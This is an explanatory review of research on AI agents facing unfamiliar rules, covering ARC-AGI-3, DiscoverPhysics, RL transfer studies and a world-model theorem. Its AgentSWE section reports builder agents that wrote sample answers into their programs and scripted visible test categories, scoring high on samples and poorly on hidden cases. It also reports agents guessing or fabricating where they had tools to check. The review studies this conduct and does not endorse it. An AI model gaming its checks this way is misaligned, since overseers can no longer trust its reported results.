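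In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra also beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, and on average it needed slightly less than half as many actions. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. It now thinks a leading model usually needs about as few actions as a person once it understands a game's rules. People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games.

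### Where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

Earlier failures show more about how agents handle unfamiliar rules. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers studied 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the hidden games. They wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the traces against it, and checked the findings by hand.

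In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player copies a painted pattern by turning a bucket the right way and dipping it. By its fourth step, Opus had found that one button turned the bucket, and by its sixth, that another poured paint. It scored zero. This is failed generalisation, since Opus had found both facts it needed but never combined them.

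The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It then spent its actions testing things that only made sense in Breakout, so it would have done better without that stored knowledge.

The models could pass a level without learning the rule they needed for the next one. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy enough for the mistake not to matter. The next level required it to match and push shapes, but by then Opus assumed that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. In another game, ar25, it correctly discovered on the second level that it could move the axis of a mirror,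 but then invented rules about punching holes.

Opus and GPT-5.5 failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it confidently, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and sometimes described the right one, but didn't commit to it. A reminder to consider alternatives might therefore help Opus but make GPT-5.5 worse.

ARC Prize gives no counts for these failures, so "most common" is only its judgement. GPT-5.5's traces also came from special runs that prompted it to explain itself, because it doesn't normally reveal its reasoning. The biggest problem is that the harness may have caused some of the failures. A model that loses its reasoning after each move will have trouble combining what it saw at step 4 with what it saw at step 6, or remembering why it won the last level. OpenAI examined attempts by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that much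 of its confusion came from the harness. Lost memory can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, though it may have made the mistake harder to correct.

### DiscoverPhysics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses invented laws of physics instead of games. An agent must discover how particles move in 22 simulated worlds, 11 of which are public. In one world, gravity comes partly from ten invisible particles. In another, a steady drift pushes everything in one direction. Others contain three kinds of particle that look identical but respond differently, or a force that fades unusually fast with distance.

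The agent is told only that the laws may differ from our own. In each of up to 16 rounds, it can choose where to place some test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them. The simulator then returns their positions and velocities with a little random error. The agent can also propose a law and ask a program to fit the law's constants to the data. At the end, it submits a short explanation and a Python program that predicts the particles' motion.

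To pass, the agent must write a program whose mean squared error on new particles, divided by the variance of their paths, is below 0.1. Its explanation must also score at least 9 out of 10 when a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades it using a marking guide written by experts. This second requirement should catch agents that fit a flexible formula to the data without understanding the cause.

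One of the public worlds shows how much depends on the choice of experiment. Its force varies with time as cos(πt/2), so it attracts at t = 0, repels as strongly at t = 2, and attracts again at t = 4. An agent that measures only up to t = 0.1 will see the force weaken by about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from the random error. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the particles' velocities were oscillating, chose longer measurements and found the law in four rounds. In another, it guessed a constant force, took shorter and shorter measurements, and submitted the wrong law in the fifth round.

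Both runs used the same model with the same stored knowledge, and differed only in the random sampling of text. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain the failure. The agent didn't gather the evidence that would have contradicted its guess.

Eleven models attempted each world five times:

| Model | Worlds passed in a single attempt (average) | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts | Average explanation score (0–1) |
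|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% | 0.22 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 0% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |

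Only Opus 4.7 passed about half of the worlds, and only with five attempts, though Wiemann and colleagues describe the strongest models as doing so. An operator who ran it once on a new problem would get a correct answer about a quarter of the time, and would have no marking guide to tell whether the answer was correct.

GPT-5.5 predicted the particles' motion more accurately than Opus, with a typical normalised error of 0.002 against 0.01, but passed fewer worlds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to adopt a law early and then adjust the constants. Its explanations stopped improving significantly after four rounds, while Opus's kept improving up to the limit of 16.

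However, the explanation score can be too strict. In one world, Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force that predicted the new particles almost perfectly. It scored only 5 out of 10 because it hadn't identified the fractional Laplacian, the unusual mathematical operator from which the designers had derived the force. In two dimensions, that operator produces an inverse-square force when its exponent is one half. The designers' formula has the constant this case would produce, 1/(2π) or about 0.16, and the agent's fitted constant was 0.17. Qwen3.5 may therefore have lost half the marks for describing the right law in simpler terms.

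As a control, Wiemann and colleagues ran a version in which the computer placed the test particles at random. The agent still saw the results and proposed laws, so any difference in its score should come from its choice of experiments. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments. The open-source models did about equally well either way. They may have designed poor experiments or been unable to learn much from good ones. Giving them the experiments that Opus chose would help show which.

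### Ignored evidence

Wiemann and colleagues then examined every run on the public worlds in which Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 failed to predict the motion accurately enough. Opus 4.7 summarised each run and assigned it to the stage at which it went wrong:

| What went wrong | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 3 | 5 |
| Did not extract the relevant signal from the data | 1 | 0 |
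| Saw the signal but drew the wrong inference | 10 | 5 |
| Met a contradiction and did not act on it | 8 | 2 |
| Had the right idea but submitted faulty code | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

Only 8 of the 50 runs fall in the category closest to missing knowledge, where the agent never considered the right kind of law. Classifying the same runs by the ability the agent lacked puts 15 in a similar category, so the boundaries are loose. Even these runs may not involve missing knowledge. No agent proposed hidden particles in the world with invisible matter, although both models must have been trained on a great deal of text about dark matter. The models probably contained the idea but failed to retrieve it.

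In half of the runs, the agent either drew the wrong inference from a signal it had seen or ignored a contradiction. In one run with invisible matter, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could produce and attributed this to noise and chaotic motion. In the world with three kinds of particle, it twice worked out from the data that the particles responded differently, then discarded the finding as overfitting. These are examples of failed generalisation, because the agent found the crucial fact but didn't use it.

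Some of the coding failures have little to do with discovery. In the simplest electrical world, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct force but failed on a test particle that passed straight through the source, where the calculated force becomes infinite. The analysis also leaves out runs that predicted the motion well but explained it badly. In addition, Opus labelled its own failures, and language models do this kind of labelling poorly.

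According to Wiemann and colleagues' summary, other studies also find that agents disregard evidence. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García and colleagues analysed agents' traces in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces, and revised a belief because something had refuted it in only 26%. This happened even when they reached the right answer, so marking only the answers would not have revealed it.

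NewtonBench, from 2025, has 324 tasks that alter known laws in 12 areas of physics. The best models solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks, and even a small amount of noise halved performance. An altered law keeps the general form of the original, so a model can find much of the answer by recalling the original and adjusting it. Recalling known laws helps less in DiscoverPhysics because the agent often has to work out which things matter. Newer models would probably do better on both.

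### How people correct wrong beliefs

Liu, Warrier and colleagues asked paid volunteers to think aloud while playing the public games in ARC-AGI-3. They collected 144 completed games from 64 people and compared them mainly with 119 completed by language-model agents in three purpose-built harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling. The researchers checked 100 of its judgements about when a player first understood a rule, and 97 were correct.

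People also mistake new games for familiar ones. They drew analogies with something outside the game in 25.7% of their runs, compared with 21.8% for the agents. One person playing BP35 thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake in ls20, but it failed because it kept acting on the analogy.

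There is a similar contrast in cn04, a game about connecting shapes. One human player believed that a shape had to enter another before its length could change, but later found that clicking the shape's white end was enough and retracted the earlier explanation. In ARC Prize's traces of the same game, Opus 4.7 found a move that worked, but then pursued a false theory about making whole shapes overlap.

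The successful agents, however, corrected their mistakes about as often as people did:

| | People (144 runs) | Agents (119 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs about a rule | 15 | 593 |
| Later corrected | 11 (73%) | 451 (76%) |
| Failed attempts at a goal | 1,002 | 822 |
| Later recovered from | 916 (91%) | 728 (89%) |
| Said they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation | 79 | 29 |

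The agents recorded about five wrong beliefs per game, and people about one in every ten games. Much of this difference could come from how the two groups report their beliefs. Agents write exact claims in notes and code, while people may not mention a belief. People were also less precise, giving only a rough description of at least one rule in half of their runs, compared with 14.3% of the agents' runs. Someone who says an enemy "follows me" hasn't said when it moves, so they can't be wrong about that, but they may know enough to lead it away.

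People explored unfamiliar situations without a particular hypothesis in 40.6% of their information-gathering actions, compared with 10.7% for the agents. Both groups spent about half of these actions testing a hypothesis. The agents' exploration figure is low partly because 35.5% of their actions mixed several purposes. Still, an agent that always starts with a hypothesis could easily miss a rule it hasn't thought of, as the agents in DiscoverPhysics missed the invisible matter.

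These comparisons include only players who succeeded. The human data leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, and the agents had harnesses that helped them remember and test their ideas. The recordings therefore show that successful people and agents recover from errors at similar rates, but not whether people who fail at these games get stuck the way Opus 4.7 did.

### What the rapid gains imply

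A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, on hidden games, is hard to reconcile with a general claim that language models can't handle unfamiliar rules. It does not settle whether the models have gone outside their training distribution, which Howard believes they cannot do. Although these games were new to Astra, its training may have included similar ones.

Developers had plenty of opportunity to train on similar games. ARC Prize released a preview in July 2025 and 25 public games in March 2026, and a company could have produced many more in the same style. The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, used still puzzles instead of games, and Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24%. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI or Anthropic did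 anything similar for ARC-AGI-3.

Extra training can't explain all of the gains, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games when OpenAI changed only the harness. Some of the ability therefore already existed, and scores in spring were low partly because the tests failed to measure it.

DiscoverPhysics also suggests that novelty alone does not determine how hard a task is. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% on the hidden games but passed 22% and 26% of the physics worlds per attempt, although the rules were new to them in both cases. The scoring systems differ too much for an exact comparison. But in a physics task, a model can use familiar equations, write code and fit data, all of which it has practised extensively. A game made of coloured cells lets it use much less of that practice, so the familiarity of a task's form may matter as much as whether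 its rules are new.

GPT-5.5 also did far better than GPT-5.4, which passed 0.9% of the worlds per attempt. Both models came out before the benchmark, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained them on it. The improvement could still have come from training on other scientific problems. That would make the agent more useful for scientific work, but it wouldn't prove that the agent can handle every kind of unfamiliar task.

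In RoboQuest's kitchens, Astra often failed to look for the evidence it needed, so its skill at exploring puzzle games evidently didn't fully carry over. If it had learned to explore unfamiliar worlds in general, it should have done well in other settings where the rules are hidden.

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world. Liu, Warrier and colleagues suggest games that contradict common expectations, hide important information, involve chance or delay the effects of an action. These changes would make the games harder for people too, but models' scores should fall much more than people's if practice on ordinary puzzle games explains most of the recent progress. If models have learned to explore more generally, their scores should fall about as much as people's.

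## Whether training in one domain carries over to another

Suppose a developer trains the accounting agent on a few hundred repair invoices from the invented country, and it then books them correctly. This success doesn't show why the agent failed before, because training should help whether it lacked knowledge or failed to generalise. It may have needed only the 2% rule, which the training supplied. But someone who blames failed generalisation would answer that the model had already seen many thresholds in tax codes and leases, and that an accountant with this background could apply a new one after reading it once.

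It is more informative to add a second country with a different rule, which the training never mentioned:

| Test | If the agent only lacked the rule | If the agent applies new rules badly |
|---|---|---|
| First country, before training, with the rule in the prompt | Mostly right | Often wrong |
| First country, after training, without the rule in the prompt | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| Second country, after training, with its rule in the prompt | Mostly right, as it would have been before training | Often wrong, unless the training improved its handling of rules in general |

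People usually cite the middle row, which is the only one where the two explanations agree.

The method of training matters too. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct examples, which can contain new facts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program adjusts its weights to make the choices in its better-scoring attempts more likely. A common version compares several attempts at the same task and gives each one an advantage of

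(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0, the successes get +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. So when this kind of reinforcement learning fixes a failure, the model could usually already do some of the tasks. It may still pick up facts during training, such as which commands the software accepts.

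### Training in one environment and testing in another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used this method on two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have three and seven billion parameters. The agents worked in five text environments, where they looked for products in an online shop (WebShop), answered questions using a search engine (SearchQA), crafted Minecraft items (TextCraft), did household chores (ALFWorld) and moved around a grid of rooms (BabyAI).

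Training on easy tasks carried over well to hard ones in the same environment, except in SearchQA. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7B model improved from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100 on the hard ones. In ALFWorld, it improved from 21.4 to 89.7. In SearchQA, it improved only from 10.4 to 21.1, and training on all the tasks raised its score to just 26.6. Some of those questions may have depended on facts that the model had not learned and did not retrieve, although answers also had to match the reference exactly to count as correct.

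Training carried over much less to other environments. These are the 7B model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each test task:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
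| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The 7B model gained an average of 41 points in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained 51 and 3.3 points. About 60% of the 7B model's gain in other environments came from tests in BabyAI, which shows the agent a list of valid actions at every step. Without those tests, the average gain falls to 1.7 points.

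The largest gain outside the training environment was in WebShop after training on SearchQA. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the original model pasted the whole request into the shop's search bar and got irrelevant products, while the trained model searched for the key details and picked the right item. This fits the missing-knowledge explanation, because better searching helps an agent find whatever information it lacks. But training on WebShop barely helped with SearchQA.

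In the worst result, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions, which WebShop doesn't provide. That can't be the full explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

The models could learn all five environments, so the weak transfer doesn't reflect a lack of capacity. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft and still scored 86.3 in WebShop. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a mix of them.

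It is less clear what the models learned from each environment. Xi and colleagues think training transferred poorly to ALFWorld and SearchQA partly because these environments check actions strictly and give unhelpful feedback. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens". So some of the 65-point gain from training in ALFWorld may have come from learning how to phrase commands, which is knowledge a manual could supply. Testing the untrained model with a detailed manual would show how much of the gain came from this knowledge.

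### Errors inside and outside the training environment

Xi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini sort the failed runs into eight types:

| Error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Instruction misinterpretation | Misunderstands the request or answers in the wrong format |
| Guessing or fabrication | Relies on memory or a guess instead of using its tools |
| Action execution failure | Gives a command that the environment can't interpret, or that refers to no object there |
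| Constraint prioritisation failure | Breaks an essential requirement to meet a minor one |
| Confirmation bias | Becomes confident of an answer and stops checking it |
| State or memory inconsistency | Contradicts itself, or repeats steps it has finished |
| Logic or numerical deficit | Makes a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic |
| Termination protocol failure | Stops too early or omits the command that ends the task |

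In WebShop, state or memory inconsistency accounted for 4.3% of failures when the agent had trained there and 21.9% when it had trained elsewhere. Agents fail far more often in environments they haven't trained in, so the number of these errors must have risen even more than their share. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agents struggle to pick out what matters from large amounts of information. That would be failed generalisation, since the page already contains the information.

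Other errors hardly depended on where the agent had trained. Guessing or fabrication made up 23.8% of failures in SearchQA for agents trained there and 21.2% for agents trained elsewhere. Confirmation bias exceeded 10% everywhere. Reinforcement learning made the agents more successful, but they remained overconfident even in the environments where they had trained.

The eight types can't show how often knowledge was missing, because none of them covers failures caused by a missing fact that the agent had no way to look up. The labels are also uncertain, because language models often misclassify agents' failures.

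### When training elsewhere does harm

The small average gain in unfamiliar environments may not be typical. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on one of four environments and tested it on the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). In their fullest comparison, the model gained between 20 and 61 points in the environment it trained in, but its score fell in all 12 tests in other environments, by about 4 points on average.

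Some of this is forgetting. Before the reinforcement learning, the model had imitated examples from every environment except Sokoban, so it had already learned skills that it could lose. In another comparison, a model that had briefly practised in WebShop scored 34.4 there, but only 15.0 after training on Sokoban.

Agents got worse even at tasks similar to those they trained on. SciWorld and ALFWorld both involve finding and handling objects in rooms, yet training on ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18.0 to 10.0, while training on Sokoban lowered it only to 13.0. Liu, Guan and colleagues say that Sokoban therefore generalises better, though it would be more accurate to say that training on it reduces the score less. They suggest that agents keep more of their general ability if they train in environments with long descriptions and long plans, but acknowledge that four environments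 are too few to establish this.

But they also tested half of the idea directly, by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, in about half of the training runs without changing the task. This usually improved performance in other domains. After ordinary training on WebShop, the model's ALFWorld score fell from 21.9 to 17.0, but with the irrelevant details it rose to 25.8. A wall's colour supplies no useful knowledge about household chores, so the better explanation is that ordinary training had made the model rely on narrow features of WebShop, and the extra text forced it to pick out what mattered.

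SciWorld provides some evidence for the opposite view. The original model scored 3.1%, and its score stayed near zero after extensive reinforcement learning, presumably because it had so few successes to learn from. After imitating expert demonstrations, it scored 18.0%, and reinforcement learning then added 20 points. The demonstrations probably contained procedures that the model didn't know or was very unlikely to try.

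### How far the new task is from the old one

"Unseen" can mean anything from a new name in a familiar request to an entirely new program. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, measured three distances on Android phones. They started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had already imitated many recorded sessions, and tested how much reinforcement learning improved it:

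| What was new in the test | Example | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The details of a request | Adding a different contact | 26.1% |
| The type of request | Making a playlist after learning to queue songs | 15.7% |
| The app | Using the camera after training on the calendar | 8.3% |

Howard's account of interpolation predicts the decline, but so does the view that the difference is only one of degree. The 8.3% is also imprecise, because the test with new apps had just 48 tasks in five apps.

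Gu and colleagues then improved performance on the new apps by 10.4% with "few-shot adaptation". *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) describes this as adapting the model itself using interactions with the new apps, rather than putting a few examples in the prompt, which is what the term often means. Training helped here too, but the result is just as ambiguous, because the model may have learned where the buttons are, or it may have needed practice to use buttons it could already see.

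In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the user's goal fixed and changed only the app. Setting an alarm for 6 p.m., for example, is the same task in any clock app. Eleven agents succeeded 38.7% of the time in apps from AndroidWorld, a well-known test, and 27.3% in other apps of the same kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on tasks adapted from AndroidWorld fell by 29 points.

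Developers may well have trained their agents on AndroidWorld's apps. But memorising particular tasks can't explain the gap, because the gap was just as large for new tasks that Tran and colleagues wrote. The new apps may simply be harder to use. A person could complete every task in every app, but Tran and colleagues don't report whether people also found the new apps harder.

### Imitation or reinforcement

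Many researchers believe that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorising and reinforcement learning encourages generalising. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with similar amounts of computing. Both versions became nearly perfect at simple map and calculation tasks. Lv and colleagues then changed the tools, for instance by replacing meaningful names with random ones such as "Tool_2A3D", or by making a tool multiply by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The documentation was correct in both cases, so an agent that read it had all the information it needed.

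Both versions got worse under such changes. The one trained by imitation kept relying on memorised tool names and sequences of actions. The one trained by reinforcement relied more on what the tools did, but was bad at recognising unsolvable tasks. Lv and colleagues blame this on its rewards, which favoured reaching an answer.

The choice of training examples may matter more than the training method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can generalise as well as or better than reinforcement learning if the training data are suitable. As a remedy, Lv and colleagues add errors and altered names to the examples. Like the irrelevant wall colours, these changes discourage a model from relying on details that happen to stay the same during training.

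### Fitting the examples

An agent can also fail to generalise without leaving its domain. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements, for jobs such as translating scientific papers or analysing databases. Each coding agent could test its work on two sample cases and get feedback. Wang and colleagues then ran the finished agent on six hidden cases.

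In 11 runs, the builder finished with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the samples, but the agents it built averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One builder had written the answers to both samples into its program. In a repeat of the database task, two builds by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 on the samples but 11.0 and 6.5 on the hidden cases.

These hidden cases came from the same job and tested things that the requirement stated. As an accounting example, suppose the builder is told to add together all invoices for one repair, but both samples contain a single invoice, and it delivers an agent that never adds anything. The builder had the instruction it needed, so this is failed generalisation, but it is little evidence of how the builder would cope with an unfamiliar profession. In a new domain, an agent may study its instructions carefully and still fail because they use concepts it doesn't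 understand.

The 9.9 may also include ordinary software faults. Across all the building tasks, 58% of the hidden-case runs that Wang and colleagues traced failed basic checks, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. A separate set of tasks, in which the builder improved an existing agent, allows a clearer comparison because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. Builders raised the score by 13.1 points on the visible cases and by 1.8 on the hidden ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, sorted tasks by keyword and followed a prepared script for each visible category. On one test, this raised its visible score by 59.4 points and lowered its hidden score by 15.1.

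### Instructions and examples instead of training

If an agent lacks only information, a document in the prompt should work about as well as training. Yang and colleagues' work on harnesses is the best evidence that it sometimes does. Without changing any weights, they closed the gap between a small model and a much larger one in seven of 21 combinations of model and business task.

The improved harnesses helped by 21.1% more when all the instances of a task followed a similar workflow than when the instances were most varied. They also helped stronger small models more, with gains of 48.8% compared with 15.5% for weaker ones. Yang and colleagues infer that a harness can't fully replace abilities that the model lacks. CL-bench showed that much stronger models can also fail, even with all the material in the prompt.

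Worked examples also help, up to a point. On two of their tasks, Wang and colleagues varied the number of sample cases the builder could use:

| Task | No samples | Two samples | Four samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Turning documents into slides | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

Each figure averages only three builds, and the results varied widely, so four samples may not be worse than two. The first two samples clearly helped, perhaps because they showed the builder what a finished result should look like. Detailed instructions helped less reliably. Prescribing a design for the slide-making agent lowered its score from 29.6 to 7.4.

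Instructions also need to contain information the agent lacks. Tran and colleagues gave phone agents a list of intermediate goals, written without looking at the app. This raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 in the other five. The list included the steps but not where to find the controls, and the agents could probably have worked out most of the steps themselves. A page from the app's manual would have been a better test of whether supplying information helps.

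Yang and colleagues' system still relied on a kind of training. It ran the agent on practice tasks, analysed its mistakes and rewrote the harness until the agent improved. It put the lessons into instructions, tools and checks instead of weights, but it still needed practice tasks with known answers. A company that approves budgets every month can provide those, but an operator with a single unfamiliar job usually can't.

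## Whether language models already contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned to predict its environment. LeCun and others who say that language models lack a world model have to account for this result.

If the proof by Richens and colleagues is right, an agent that copes with enough tasks contains a predictor, even if it has no separate one. That would count against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could look at what is in front of it, react and look again without representing the world internally. Many later agents had seemed to support him, because they coped with a range of tasks without a separate predictor.

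### The proof

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It always sees the whole state and has at least two possible actions. The probabilities P(s' | s, a) never change. The agent is deterministic, so it makes the same choice whenever the history and the goal are the same.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a maximum failure rate, δ, which means that on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

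In the proof, an observer works out what the agent knows from the choices it makes. Suppose an overloaded accounting server accepts each entry with 70% probability, and the observer wants to know whether the agent knows this. The agent has to post ten entries, but must first commit to one of two goals, "at most r are accepted" or "more than r are accepted". When r is 6, the second goal has a 65% chance of success, so a competent agent chooses it. When r is 7, the first goal has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. The observer can infer from this switch that the acceptance probability is between about 64% and 74%. With 100 entries instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

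By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer recovers the whole world model from the agent's choices, without looking inside it. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. If P is the true probability and P̂ the recovered one, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a true probability of 90%, the largest possible errors are:

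| Goal depth | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14 points | 19 points | 42 points |
| 101 | 4.5 points | 6 points | 13 points |
| 1,001 | 1.4 points | 1.9 points | 4.2 points |

Roughly quadrupling the depth halves the error. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have an accurate model even if it often fails. For an almost perfect agent, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

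The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 attempts, an agent with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% could misestimate its probability by almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true value. The agent could therefore be competent without knowing that the event can happen.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which only ever have to reach a goal with their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It will choose the same button whether that button works 90% of the time and the alternative 60%, or that button works 51% of the time and the alternative 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about the size of any particular probability, so the agent doesn't need a world model.

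### Why it does not settle the matter for language models

The failure rate δ applies to every goal separately. An agent that completes half of its tasks but always fails the other half has a δ of 1, not 0.5, which makes the bound uninformative. If the agent and the software it uses are both deterministic, the agent either always achieves a particular goal or never does. Any δ below 1 then requires it to achieve every achievable goal up to depth n, and no current agent comes close to that in accounting.

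Richens and colleagues tested a weaker condition in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts. So the result probably doesn't depend on perfect reliability, although 20 states are very few compared with a set of company accounts.

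Another extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), covers agents that see only part of the state or make random choices. Most language-model agents do both. The world model that can be recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate.

The bigger problem is that the theorem applies to agents that already do well in an environment, whereas the question here is why agents do badly in unfamiliar ones. An agent's skill at programming may show that it has a good model of how a command line behaves, but not that it has a good model of an accounting package it has never used. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn some environments by interacting with them.

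They also point out that an agent needs more knowledge to move to a new environment than to pursue new goals in an old one. Suppose the "post" button in a piece of software is grey whenever a month is locked, and only then. An agent can achieve every goal in this software without knowing whether the lock makes the button grey or the grey button causes the lock. In a new version where the button is also grey during backups, an agent that has the cause backwards will wrongly conclude during a backup that the month is locked.

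Nor does the theorem show that a successful agent uses its world model to plan, only that the information is present in its behaviour.

### How well language models predict what happens next

A more direct approach is to give a model the history and the next action, and ask it to predict how the environment will respond. Ordinary text gives models some practice at this. According to Zhu, it can also teach them to infer which action led to a result, through sentences such as "I got an error because I had posted to a locked month".

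In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in five text environments. Besides the simulated household, laboratory and shop from the transfer experiments, they used TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, and StableToolBench, where the model has to predict the replies of online services. They tested commercial models with and without three examples, and also trained two small models on recorded sessions. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly and also correctly predicted whether the task was complete:

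| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | GPT-5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 67.1% | 99.9% |
| Laboratory (SciWorld) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 49.4% | 98.6% |
| Adventure games (TextWorld) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 44.3% | 70.6% |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 65.9% | 79.1% |
| Online services (StableToolBench) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

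Exact matching can mark a model wrong even when it predicts the right outcome, because TextWorld can describe the same room in several ways. In the household, "pick up pillow 1" fails because the software only accepts "take pillow 1 from bed 1". Three examples can teach a model some of these conventions, which helps explain why they raised Claude's household score by 12 points.

However, the household and laboratory tests were easier than they look, because the predictor received a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards and drawers, which the agent couldn't see. A score of 99.9% therefore means that the trained model could keep track of the objects and predict how the household software responds to commands, not that it could infer what was in a closed drawer.

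Predicting the replies of online services often requires facts as well as an understanding of how the service works. In one example, the agent asked for the codes of Japanese banks. The trained predictor produced a list in the right format, but the codes were false and the banks included an invented "MUKAMAL BANK". The predictor had learned how the service responds but lacked the contents of its database, so at least some poor predictions are due to missing knowledge.

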